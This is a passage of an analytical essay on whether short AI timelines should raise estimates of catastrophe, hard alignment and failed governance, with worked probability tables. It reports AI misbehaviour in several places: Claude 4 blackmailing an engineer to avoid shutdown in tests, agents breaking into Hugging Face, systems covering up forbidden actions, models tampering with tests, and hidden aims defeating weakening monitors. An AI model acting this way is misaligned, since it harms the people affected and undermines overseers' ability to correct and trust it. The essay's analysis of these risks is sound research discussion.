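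Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, thinks researchers could now use extra time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models could not deceive anyone effectively or act coherently in the world. He compared studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an almost endless source of insight, and believes an extra year or two before they reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

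Soares thought the time was already valuable in 2023. Commenting that year on a draft of OpenAI's strategy, he wrote that if progress in capabilities stopped immediately, there would be many years of alignment work to catch up on, especially in understanding what happens inside the models. Amodei's view suits his company, which spent those years building larger models. But he now asks for a slowdown that would cost his company money, so his view that time is valuable in 2026 is harder to dismiss. Both men would now expect a lost year to increase the risk, but they disagree about whether the years lost before 2023 mattered.

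### Altman's safest quadrant

Early arrival could even be safer if time spent with powerful systems is worth much more than time spent waiting for them. Altman made this argument in 2023 in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which considered four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. According to the passage quoted in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion, many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". Coordination seemed easier with short timelines, which would also leave less of a compute overhang and so probably make takeoff slower. A slower takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

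The forum essay that reconstructs Altman's position gives several reasons for it. In 2023 only a handful of companies led the field. All of them were Western, most took the risks seriously, and they were easy to identify because they needed huge amounts of computing power. If development were delayed, more companies and countries could join the race, and developers could be less cautious. Most of the useful safety work might have to wait for very powerful systems, and governments tend to regulate things only once they have seen them.

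In the essay, Altman also concedes that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be safer still. He therefore claims only that short timelines make a slow takeoff so much more likely that they are safer on balance. The hypothetical risks of catastrophe below show what this claim requires.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 15% | 35% |
| Long timelines | 10% | 30% |

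Long timelines are safer by five percentage points in both columns. But if takeoff has a 70% chance of being slow when timelines are short and a 30% chance when they are long, the overall risk is 21% with short timelines and 24% with long ones, so Altman's conclusion holds. Because a slow takeoff is 20 points safer than a fast one, short timelines have to raise the probability of a slow takeoff by more than 25 points to outweigh the five-point difference.

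In Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model, learning that AGI will come much sooner makes a *fast* takeoff more likely by roughly 15 to 20 percentage points. If the chance of a slow takeoff is 45% with short timelines and 60% with long ones, the overall risk in the example is 26% with short timelines and 18% with long ones. Altman's argument needs a larger effect in the opposite direction. A big enough compute overhang could produce it, but nobody has shown that the overhang is that big.

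One critic of the essay objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because how fast AI improves depends mostly on the technology. Companies do have some control over when AGI arrives, so a company that speeds up development in the hope of a slow takeoff may get a short timeline and a fast takeoff, the most dangerous combination in the table.

Another reader replied that acceleration could still be the better bet, and imagined two worlds. In the first, the technology makes a fast takeoff unavoidable and alignment is hard, so humanity has a 1% chance of survival if companies hold back and none if they accelerate. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and acceleration raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, accelerating gives a 25% chance of survival and holding back gives 3%. The reasoning is valid, but the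 conclusion depends almost entirely on the jump from 5% to 50%. If acceleration lowered the chance of survival in the second world, as the race model implies, companies should hold back in both.

Altman's argument about time can hold without the claim about overhangs, but it depends on how much more valuable time is during takeoff than before it. A commenter on the reconstruction guessed that a six-month pause would mean about three months less later on, when systems are more powerful. On that guess, speeding up is worthwhile only if time during takeoff is more than twice as valuable as time before it. In Davidson's trade-off, people lose five years before takeoff and gain two during it, so they are better off only if a year of takeoff is worth more than two and a half ordinary years.

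Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that the true ratio was well above that in 2023. If he is right, Altman may have been right then that it was worth giving up some early years. But the same reasoning leads to a different conclusion in 2026, because once powerful systems exist, the remaining years are the valuable ones, and a company that keeps accelerating uses up the time it was supposed to be saving.

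Whether the companies slow down will test Altman's claim that an early group of leaders would coordinate, and there is some evidence that they might. OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it would slow its model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in September Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, Elon Musk publicly agreed, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering it. Even this much agreement would have been difficult in a larger and more international field.

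So far, though, they have agreed mostly in words. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Anthropic itself dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses this change among other criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, and Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also says that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was proposing laws to require such coordination, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

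LessWrong readers were suspicious of Altman's motives from the start. Several thought that a company that wanted to build AGI quickly would naturally find reasons why doing so was safe. One argued that releasing ChatGPT had intensified the race and so made coordination harder. Another noted that Altman later tried to raise money for chip manufacturing, which would increase the supply of computing power he had warned about. But a third pointed out that OpenAI had delayed GPT-4 partly to avoid accelerating the field. These doubts about Altman's motives are a reason not to count his endorsement as extra evidence for the argument, though they don't settle whether it is sound.

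A slow takeoff has also become less likely. Altman told an interviewer in India that takeoff is going faster than he originally expected, according to vibecodehq's *Sam Altman*. Amodei says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation. If they are right, short timelines will come without the slow takeoff that was supposed to make them safe.

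### Early, middle and late arrival

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Most arguments about timelines compare "short" with "long", as if the risk must rise or fall steadily between them. The paper mainly advises people on when to spend money and effort, which requires estimating how dangerous each date would be.

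Forethought thinks that an AI takeover is probably less likely if full automation comes later, because more people and money would have gone into preventing one and science would have had eight or eighteen more years to produce useful ideas. It also expects a later takeoff to be slower, partly because the fastest feedback loops, such as better software, are likely to be automated first. A slower takeoff would help because many safety plans use trusted weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones, which works only if the stronger ones are not too far ahead.

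Forethought thinks the best argument on the other side is that today's kind of AI may be unusually safe. Current models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train them to behave well, so they already have a detailed understanding of what people value, unlike an AI that learned only by winning strategy games. AGI that arrives soon will probably be of this kind, while later AGI might be a different kind that is harder to align. Forethought counts this in favour of early arrival but doesn't think it is enough to reverse its overall judgement.

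AI takeover is only one kind of catastrophe, and the others follow a different pattern. Two of the researchers, Mia and Will, separately estimated how likely the world is to avoid other disasters over the next century or so, given that no AI takes over. The table shows the corresponding chances of disaster, with Mia's estimate first and Will's second. "Extreme concentration of power" means that fewer than 20 people control nearly all of the world's resources.

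| Full automation of AI research | Extreme concentration of power | Other catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | At least one of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 24%, 20% | 3%, 1.5% | 26%, 21% |
| 2035 | 20%, 13.5% | 4%, 3% | 23%, 16% |
| 2045 | 25%, 20% | 5%, 4.5% | 29%, 24% |

In both sets of figures, the middle date, 2035, is the safest. In 2027, a fast takeoff could let a small group in the United States seize power before anyone could stop them. Mia put the risk of such a coup, if the United States dominates, at about 22% in 2027 and 10% in 2035. By 2045 that risk is lower still, but China is more likely to be the leading power, and both researchers think a Chinese lead would be more likely to put power in very few hands. The chance of a war or an engineered pandemic is higher for each later date, because the dangerous period before superintelligence lasts longer.

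So someone who moves their forecast from 2035 to 2027 should raise their estimate of these other disasters by three to five percentage points, but someone who moves it from 2045 to 2027 should lower that estimate by two or three, because they skip the long period of rivalry and danger. Forethought gives no figures for the risk of takeover itself, but a small difference in that risk would make 2027 more dangerous overall than 2045. If takeover has a 20% chance in 2027, for example, its chance in 2045 would only have to be below about 17%. Forethought's reasons for expecting a lower risk of takeover on longer timelines seem strong enough to justify a difference of three points.

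These estimates deserve little weight individually. The researchers call most of their numbers "illegible guesses", and say that on a different day they might have judged short timelines best for the future. Much of the advantage they give to 2035 comes from guesses about which values will prevail, and many people would not count those as part of the probability of catastrophe. Mia and Will also share assumptions about China, so their estimates are not independent. But their comparison shows that the link between timelines and risk can change direction. A person can have good reasons to think 2035 safer than 2027 without having any to think 2045 safer than 2035.

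### How large should the change be?

For most people who now have short timelines, an earlier AGI date should raise the estimated risk of catastrophe given AGI, but probably by less than the gap between pessimists' and optimists' estimates. Consider someone who gave catastrophe a 20% chance if AGI arrived, then read METR's findings about the pace of research and moved their AGI date from 2040 to 2028. Suppose they think alignment has about a two-point chance of being solved in each of the twelve lost years, or 24 points in total. If faster AI progress also speeds up alignment enough to offset half of that loss, AGI is 12 points more likely to arrive before alignment is solved. Using the earlier figures of 60% risk if AGI arrives first and 10% if alignment is solved first, this adds six points. A fast takeoff also becomes 15 to 20 points more likely, and if it is 20 points more dangerous than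 a slow one, that adds another three or four. Their estimate should therefore rise from 20% to about 30%.

This calculation is rough, and its most uncertain input is the figure of two points a year. As with takeoff speed, people between the extremes have the most reason to revise their estimates. Someone who thinks researchers have almost no hope of solving alignment by 2040, or that they have nearly solved it already, should hardly change their estimate.

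A smaller change in forecast can matter just as much if the years it removes are more productive for alignment research. Suppose someone moves their forecast from 2030 to 2028 and agrees with Amodei that research on current models is exceptionally useful. If each of those two years would have added ten points to the chance of a solution, and faster progress again makes up for half of the loss, the risk rises by five points. Losing those two years would then set alignment research back nearly as much as losing twelve years at the slower rate. Moving from 2045 to 2035 might not change the total risk. At two points a year, the race model adds about five points for the lost decade, but Forethought's figures for other disasters fall by a similar amount, at least if extreme concentration of power counts as a catastrophe.

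How much a shorter timeline should raise the estimated probability of catastrophe also depends on why the timeline shortened. If AGI looks closer because AI is speeding up its own development, as Amodei describes, people lose the years in which they could study powerful systems. The estimate should then rise more than it would if powerful systems had arrived earlier than expected but were now improving at an ordinary pace.

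None of these cases justifies changing the conditional risk by 40 or 50 percentage points. If someone's probability that a catastrophe ever happens rises from 20% to 70% when their AGI forecast moves from 2040 to 2028, they must also have changed their mind about something else, most likely how hard alignment is.

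## Does the arrival date of powerful AI say how hard alignment is?

Someone who moves their AGI forecast from 2040 to 2028 should think alignment is more likely to fail, because researchers would have twelve fewer years to prepare. An earlier date would make alignment harder in practice, but it isn't by itself a reason to think that alignment needs more work or insight than previously supposed.

If every developer agreed to build nothing dangerous until alignment researchers had finished, the length of the wait would depend on what kind of AI the researchers were trying to align, but not on when AGI would have arrived without the agreement. Suppose two people in December 2026 both think alignment has a 30% chance of needing less than two more years of research, a 40% chance of needing two to ten years, and a 30% chance of needing longer. One expects AGI at the end of 2028 and the other at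 the end of 2036. The first should think researchers have a 70% chance of running out of time and the second a 30% chance, even though they agree on how long the research is likely to take.

Much of the apparent link between short timelines and hard alignment disappears under this test. The forum essay *analysis of global ai governance strategies* puts timelines and alignment difficulty on separate axes, and suggests that very short timelines might require a global moratorium even if alignment is easy or only moderately hard. The arrival date can still be evidence about intrinsic difficulty if we can infer something from it about the AI that will arrive.

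### Does a sudden jump connect them?

David Manheim, who works on AI governance, argued in *three possibilities about AI alignment which are orthogonal to takeoff speed* that alignment could have any of three levels of intrinsic difficulty, whether takeoff is early or late, fast or slow. At the easiest level, ordinary training gives AI systems good enough aims. At the middle level, researchers can develop methods that work, but developers who don't use them may build misaligned systems. At the hardest level, only a mathematical proof of safety would be enough, and nobody currently knows how to produce one.

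A commenter disagreed, partly because of practical difficulty, which Manheim said was a separate question. The commenter accepted this but thought intrinsic difficulty was still correlated with takeoff speed, because pessimists such as Yudkowsky expect a sudden jump in capability. In their view, AI at some point starts applying its abilities far more widely, and whatever had kept it correctable stops working at the same moment. The jump would both make takeoff fast and defeat methods researchers had developed on weaker systems.

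The commenter also noticed that people use human evolution as an analogy to argue for both conclusions. It is supposed to show that intelligence can increase abruptly and that a newly intelligent species stops pursuing what evolution selected it for. Anyone who relies on this for both beliefs should become less confident in both if they come to distrust the analogy.

Even so, the commenter thought that someone could expect a jump and still expect ordinary methods to work, if AI before the jump were already good enough to do the necessary alignment research. Manheim was less sure about that combination, but offered another reason to doubt the link with dates. Progress might be fast until AI does almost all human work, then stall for years until someone finds a new approach, and that approach might lead to either a slow or a fast takeoff.

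A sudden jump in capability is therefore stronger evidence about takeoff speed than about the arrival date. In Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model, a much earlier AGI made a fast takeoff 15 to 20 percentage points more likely. By Davidson's estimates, about 40% of takeoffs lasting under a year would involve a sudden jump, so perhaps six to eight of those points come from such takeoffs. If a jump raised the probability that alignment is intrinsically hard by 30 points, the earlier date would raise it by only about two.

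### Will the first AGI resemble today's models?

The design of the AI connects its arrival date to the difficulty of alignment more strongly. *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) argues that the date should rarely affect what alignment researchers work on. Wentworth thought it would take about 18 months to turn the best available idea into a working, tested system, and that if AGI is further away than that, researchers should look for better ideas, whether they have ten years or a hundred.

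Daniel Paleka replied that the arrival date is strongly correlated with whether the first dangerous models will look like current ones. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might fail completely on a different architecture. He thought only one insight from Anthropic's 2022 interpretability papers had a chance of applying beyond transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

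Wentworth agreed that the design mattered a great deal, but said it was a separate question because whichever design succeeds first determines the date, not the reverse. Adam Jermyn, who later joined Anthropic's alignment work, partly disagreed. He argued that if humanity lost the ability to make chips, AGI would come later for reasons unrelated to its design, and researchers would have time to discover designs that don't exist today. The date is evidence about the design whichever of them is right, so someone who only wants to know what an early date implies doesn't need to settle the disagreement.

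Another commenter argued that an early AGI would probably have a familiar design. Other people had worked out the basic principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers were testing aircraft. Similarly, if AGI is less than ten years away, most of the theory behind it probably exists already. But AI can change quickly. Modern language models went from nonexistent in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, so a very different design could plausibly arrive by the mid-2030s.

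Let s be the chance that the first AGI closely resembles today's language models, L the chance that alignment is intrinsically hard for AI of that kind, and N the chance that it is hard for a new kind. Then

P(alignment is hard) = sL + (1 − s)N.

If an earlier date raises s by Δs, it changes the probability of hard alignment by Δs × (L − N). This is a common driver, but it can raise or lower that probability, depending on whether L or N is larger. In the table, s is 90% if AGI arrives in 2029 and 40% if it arrives in 2045.

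| Is AI like today's models easier to align than a new kind? | L | N | Hard, if AGI arrives in 2029 | Hard, if AGI arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, easier | 40% | 70% | 43% | 58% |
| No difference | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| No, harder | 70% | 50% | 68% | 58% |

Someone in the first row might think, as Forethought does, that learning from human writing gives AI a head start on human values. Someone in the last row might think that nobody will ever properly understand a huge neural network, but that later researchers could design something easier to understand. An early AGI is good news about intrinsic difficulty for the first person and bad news for the second. The date can't settle which of them is right, but it gives both a reason to pay more attention to evidence from current models.

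AGI's resemblance to current models is also a matter of degree. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the discoveries that led to today's chatbots: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason step by step in 2024. It compares them to branches in an evolutionary tree, so the later AGI branches off, the more it will share with current models. AGI will very likely use neural networks, as the brain does, and probably deep learning. If it uses deep learning but not transformers, general lessons about how neural networks learn might still apply to it, but a tool that works only on transformers would not.

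### Byrnes's later and harder AGI

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to align future AI, holds an unusual combination of views. In *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*, published in June 2025, he expects an extremely fast takeoff and very hard alignment, but thinks superintelligence is "probably 5–25 years" away. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a different kind of AI, which he calls brain-like AGI, that learns roughly as the human brain does.

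Both the speed and the difficulty follow from one claim about how such an AI would learn. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. This makes them useful early, because they can reproduce what people already know, but Byrnes thinks it also limits how far they can go. Brain-like AGI would learn by trial and reward, and would have to build human-level understanding almost from scratch. Until it had nearly succeeded, it would do nothing that language models didn't already do better, so few people would notice it. After that, surpassing humans would take little extra work. Byrnes guesses that going from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two years. In *AI 2027*, by his count, the same step takes millions of person-years.

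The lack of imitation is also why Byrnes thinks alignment would be hard. A language model trained on text in which people behave decently tends to behave decently too. Byrnes imagines an AI without this mechanism watching a man queue for ice cream. It learns that queuing leads to ice cream and can use that fact, but it gains no desire to queue or to treat the man well. Its desires would come from its reward function, the code that scores what it does, and it would pursue what the code rewards even where the programmers meant something else. Brain-like AGI would also keep learning while in use, so an AI that starts with good aims might not have them a year later.

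Byrnes uses a difficult mathematical proof to illustrate how much of language models' ability comes from imitation. He supposes that an untrained model would produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, a model trained only to imitate text with a probability of 0.1%, and a fully trained one with a probability of 30%. On those invented figures, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which training raises the probability. He expects language models to lose some of what makes them safe if developers instead rely more and more on rewarding success. An early AGI could then be the same kind of AI as today's models and still behave less well.

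Byrnes's theory reverses the expected link between dates and difficulty. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, updated in June 2026, he writes that people who think language models won't lead to transformative AI have little reason to be more confident about the outcome. He would be slightly *less* worried if he thought language models could get there. He also points to Sarah Constantin, who explains in an essay why she is not an "AI doomer". She grants that AGI would kill everyone by default and that giving it good values may be impossible, and disagrees with doomers mainly about whether AGI is coming soon.

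Byrnes nevertheless wants AGI to arrive later, because alignment researchers are making progress but are nowhere near ready. He can consistently want this, since delaying any given design makes it easier to align in practice. But if AGI arrives late without anyone having delayed it, that suggests it is a design he considers harder to align.

Someone who is unsure about Byrnes's theory can treat the date AGI arrives as evidence about it. Suppose they give the theory a 20% chance of being true, and think alignment is 90% likely to be hard if it is true and 50% likely if it is false. Their overall probability of hard alignment is then 58%. Suppose they also think AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if the theory is true and a 50% chance if it is false. If AGI does arrive by then, their probability for the theory falls to about 2%, and their probability of hard alignment falls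 to 51%. If AGI instead still hasn't arrived by 2035, which they considered 60% likely if the theory is true and 15% likely if it is false, their probability for the theory rises to 50% and their probability of hard alignment rises to 70%.

A long comment on *Foom & Doom 1* gives good reasons to doubt the full theory. The commenter expects a weaker version of any new kind of AI to come first, probably running on far more computing power than the final version needs. Developers could also combine the new AI with language models or train it partly by imitation, which would make takeoff smoother. Byrnes compares brain-like AGI to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, but the commenter estimates that going from a skilled human to strongly superhuman level at Go would take 30 to 300 times as much computation. Training by imitation could weaken both of Byrnes's conclusions, because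 if developers can add a large amount of human text to the new design, they may get human-like habits as well as a slower takeoff.

Language models have also done more since June 2025 than Byrnes expected. He predicted that they would remain ordinary research tools, like programming software, but METR has since attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. In his 2026 update he compares them to chess programs, which keep improving without ever posing a risk of taking over the world. A clearer test, which he proposed himself, is whether AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. If language models pass it, people who expected alignment to be hard because of his theory will need another reason to expect that.

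### When unreliable AI isn't worth using

Harder alignment could also delay AGI. A company won't hand its accounts to an AI that ignores instructions, however clever it is, so developers who can't make AI reliable may earn less and have less to spend on the next model. If so, an early AGI would be evidence that alignment was fairly easy.

This has some historical support. Training on human feedback began as a way to make models do what people want, and Astral Codex Ten lists it as a landmark discovery because it produced chatbots that people wanted to use. Without it, the funding for today's models might have come more slowly.

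But only some kinds of misalignment put customers off. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was nevertheless the company's leading model family at the time, and that alignment improved greatly with Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. A flaw that rarely appears in ordinary work need not delay a release. A model that deliberately hid its aims would cause even less delay, since it would look reliable.

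Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of being hard, and that in half of the hard cases the failures are hidden. Suppose also that AGI by 2030 has a 60% chance if alignment is easy or its failures are hidden, but a 40% chance if the failures are visible. Learning that AGI will arrive by 2030 should then lower the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to about 45%, but raise the share of hard cases with hidden failures from 50% to 60%. Early arrival is therefore mildly reassuring about alignment overall, but not about the risk of an AI that can conceal its goals.

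### What today's models show

If AGI arrives within a few years and resembles today's language models, experiments on those models are the best evidence about how hard alignment intrinsically is. The most encouraging experiments come from Kutasov and colleagues, who tried to remove the misaligned behaviour that Anthropic had found in Claude 4. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test, which reduced its rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

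They then tried training examples less similar to the test, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This worked as well as the best training on test-like dilemmas while using about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model did better on a separate audit. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI characters behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These improvements lasted through later training by reward, which Byrnes would expect to wear away some of them.

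This is evidence that at least one alarming failure was easier to fix than it looked. A small amount of well-chosen training improved behaviour in situations the training didn't cover, which is what alignment methods have to do. But the researchers already knew what the failure was and had a test for it. They also found that training directly on the test can make a model look better than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

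AI can now do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them in short runs on a single chip. Their best methods worked better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models more than four times as large. If AI can do such work in days, a forecast that alignment needs ten years of research may be a poor guide to how long it will take. But the study covered only failures that a benchmark can measure. It left out problems such as supervising an AI on work that humans can't judge, which may contain most of the intrinsic difficulty.

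*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), also from Anthropic, is less hopeful. Lindsey's team used to focus on fully understanding how models work, but now gives more attention to research that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they knew were not allowed. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also saw a sign of this, since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of their tests when the AI in the story had a different name.

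These findings are compatible. The effects of the right training can carry over widely, but developers can't yet predict which training will do this. The second point matters more for intrinsic difficulty, because developers may not be able to keep trying methods on a dangerous system until one works.

It is also getting harder to tell whether a method has worked. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that alignment "is not solved" and that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. One cause, according to Lindsey, is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

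Weaker monitoring makes good behaviour less informative about alignment. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 50% chance of being aligned, and that an aligned model has a 95% chance of passing every test. If a misaligned model would pass 40% of the time, a pass should raise their estimate to 70%. If weaker monitoring lets a misaligned model pass 70% of the time, a pass should raise it only to 58%. So although evidence from current models is most relevant if AGI comes soon, it may become less trustworthy as models get closer to AGI.

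People who know current models well can therefore think those models are well aligned and still expect alignment to be hard. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned". He thought he would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would reach on reflection over those a typical human would reach, but he remained very worried about future systems.

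For someone who finds the 2026 evidence mildly encouraging, L might be ten points below N. Moving AGI from 2045 to 2029 would lower their probability that alignment is intrinsically hard by five points because it changes which design is likely. The bottleneck might lower it by up to another five, and the greater chance of a sudden jump would raise it by about two. The net fall is perhaps eight points, though all of these inputs are guesses, and someone in the last row of the earlier table would get a small rise instead. Either change is much smaller than the 40-point gap between two people who agreed completely about how hard alignment is and differed only in preparation time.

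## Does expecting powerful AI soon give reason to doubt that institutions can cope?

"Governance will fail" can mean that governments won't have time to respond to AGI, that they will respond badly, or that they will choose not to respond. Someone who moves their AGI forecast from 2036 to 2028 has a direct reason to believe that governments won't have time. The earlier date doesn't show that officials are less able than they seemed, or less interested in controlling AI.

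These claims are easier to separate by asking what would fix each problem. A legislature that is halfway through a good law needs more time. A regulator that can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one needs better staff and better tests. A government that doesn't want to restrict AI needs a reason to change its mind, or new leaders. An adequate response needs time, will and competence together, so

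P(adequate response) = P(enough time) × P(will, given time) × P(competence, given both).

Suppose three people all give governments a 90% chance of having enough time if AGI arrives in 2036, but only a 40% chance if it arrives in 2028.

| View of governments | Will | Competence | Adequate response, AGI in 2036 | Adequate response, AGI in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 90% | 90% | 73% | 32% |
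| Mixed | 50% | 50% | 23% | 10% |
| Unfavourable | 20% | 50% | 9% | 4% |

The earlier date lowers the first person's confidence by 41 percentage points and the last person's by only five. Short timelines should therefore reduce confidence more among people who trust governments than among people who already doubted them. In every row, the person's opinion of governments' will and competence stays the same.

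Heninger asks two questions about governance, one about designing good rules and one about enforcing them. Designing good rules mostly takes competence, so answers to the first question should hardly vary with AI timelines. Enforcing them takes time as well as will, so a moderate correlation between timelines and answers to the second question would be reasonable.

The early arrival of powerful AI could also change how willing governments are to slow their own companies. A close race might make them less willing, while visibly powerful AI might make them more willing. But the date alone isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

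### What a forecast assumes about governments

The link also runs from governments to timelines. AGI will arrive by a given date only if it is feasible by then and nobody blocks it:

P(AGI by 2035) = P(feasible by 2035) × P(nobody blocks it | feasible by 2035).

Blocking here means any deliberate act that keeps AGI from arriving by a given date, such as a licensing law, a treaty or an agreement among companies. Suppose two people both think AGI has a 70% chance of being feasible by 2035. One gives blocking a 10% chance and the other gives it 40%. Their forecasts of AGI arriving by 2035 should be 63% and 42%, a gap of 21 points, although they agree about the technology. If they both thought AGI had a 20% chance of being feasible by then, the same disagreement about blocking would produce a gap of six points.

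Doubt that governments will block AGI is therefore a good reason for a shorter timeline. But someone can have a short timeline without doubting governments' competence, because governments may be able to block AGI and choose not to. A 10% chance of blocking could come from an 80% chance that governments are able to do it and a 12.5% chance that they want to, or the other way round. The forecast is 63% in both cases.

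Even the arrival of AGI would be weak evidence that governments are incompetent, because they may not have tried to stop it. Suppose someone thinks governments have a 50% chance of being able to block AGI and, independently, a 40% chance of wanting to. If AGI then arrives, the chance that they were able to block it falls to about 38%, and the chance that they wanted to falls to 25%. If the person had given them only a 5% chance of wanting to, the chance that they were able to would fall only to about 49%.

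Some forecasts leave governments out. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development, which is close to a forecast of technical feasibility alone. Someone who agrees with them about the technology but expects a pause would give a later date if a survey asked only when such a system will arrive. A survey should also ask when it would arrive if no one slowed development. Otherwise it will find that people with short timelines distrust governments, without showing whether they also expect faster technical progress.

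### Do short timelines and weak institutions have a common driver?

Korzekwa suggests that AI, institutions and civilizations are all hard to align, which would connect hard alignment with weak governance. There is some truth in this. A model may learn to tamper with its tests, and a company that has to follow its own safety plan may write one that is easy to follow. Both are rewarded for meeting a measure, whether or not they serve its purpose.

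But the two problems call for different solutions. Developers can copy a model, put it through the same situation ten thousand times and retrain it, which nobody can do with a legislature. On the other hand, legislators are human, want many of the same things as their voters, and can lose their seats. Anthropic's researchers used better training documents to greatly reduce blackmail by Claude models, but that result is no reason to expect the US Senate to perform better.

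Suppose someone gives Korzekwa's idea a 20% chance of being right. They think alignment and governance are either both hard or both easy if the idea is right, and unrelated in difficulty if it is wrong. In both cases, they give each a 50% chance of being hard. Learning that alignment is hard should then raise their probability that governance is hard from 50% to 60%. The arrival date of AGI matters much less. If moving the expected date from 2045 to 2029 lowers their probability that alignment is intrinsically hard by about eight points, this link lowers their probability that governance is hard by less than two points.

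General competence is a more plausible driver, and it gives us good reason to expect alignment and governance to succeed or fail together. In a competent civilization, researchers work on the right problems, companies hold back unsafe models and governments keep their agreements. Success in one area also helps in others. For example, if researchers could reliably read a model's aims, regulators would know which models to stop, and rival countries would find it easier to agree on a ban.

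Civilization's general level of competence is a poor reason to connect *short* timelines with bad governance. A more competent civilization would also be better at making chips and training models, so early AGI would, if anything, be a sign of competence. Someone who infers bad governance from rapid technical progress must think that skill at engineering and skill at governing are separate, in which case general competence can't explain the connection.

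Heninger's example from the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that technical progress and institutional competence are often separate. He was surprised that designing a good vaccine took only two days, and that public health agencies so readily followed political considerations instead of reasoning about probabilities. One pandemic can't show how often fast technical work coincides with poor official decisions, but this is a clear case of it. His complaint is also partly about will, since an agency may have experts and still set aside their reasoning for political reasons.

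### How quickly have governments acted?

Lack of time does not seem to be the main obstacle, since laws on AI can pass within the time that short timelines allow. Three US states have passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced models. California's SB 53 entered the legislature on 7 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act dates from 5 March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, and enforcement begins in January 2027.

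The January 2025 filing date of Illinois's AI law, SB 315, can mislead, because the bill then made only technical changes to a law on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. The AI proposal began as a separate bill on 3 February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). On 11 May its sponsor filed an AI text as an amendment to the old loan bill. The Senate passed the amended bill 52–5 on 21 May and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July. Its disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect on 1 January 2027, but developers have until 2028 to meet the requirements for safety frameworks and audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

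| Law | Introduction to signature | Signature to effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | 9½ months | 12½ months | 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315, disclosure and whistleblowers | 5 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| Illinois SB 315, frameworks and audits | 5 months | 18 months | 23 months |

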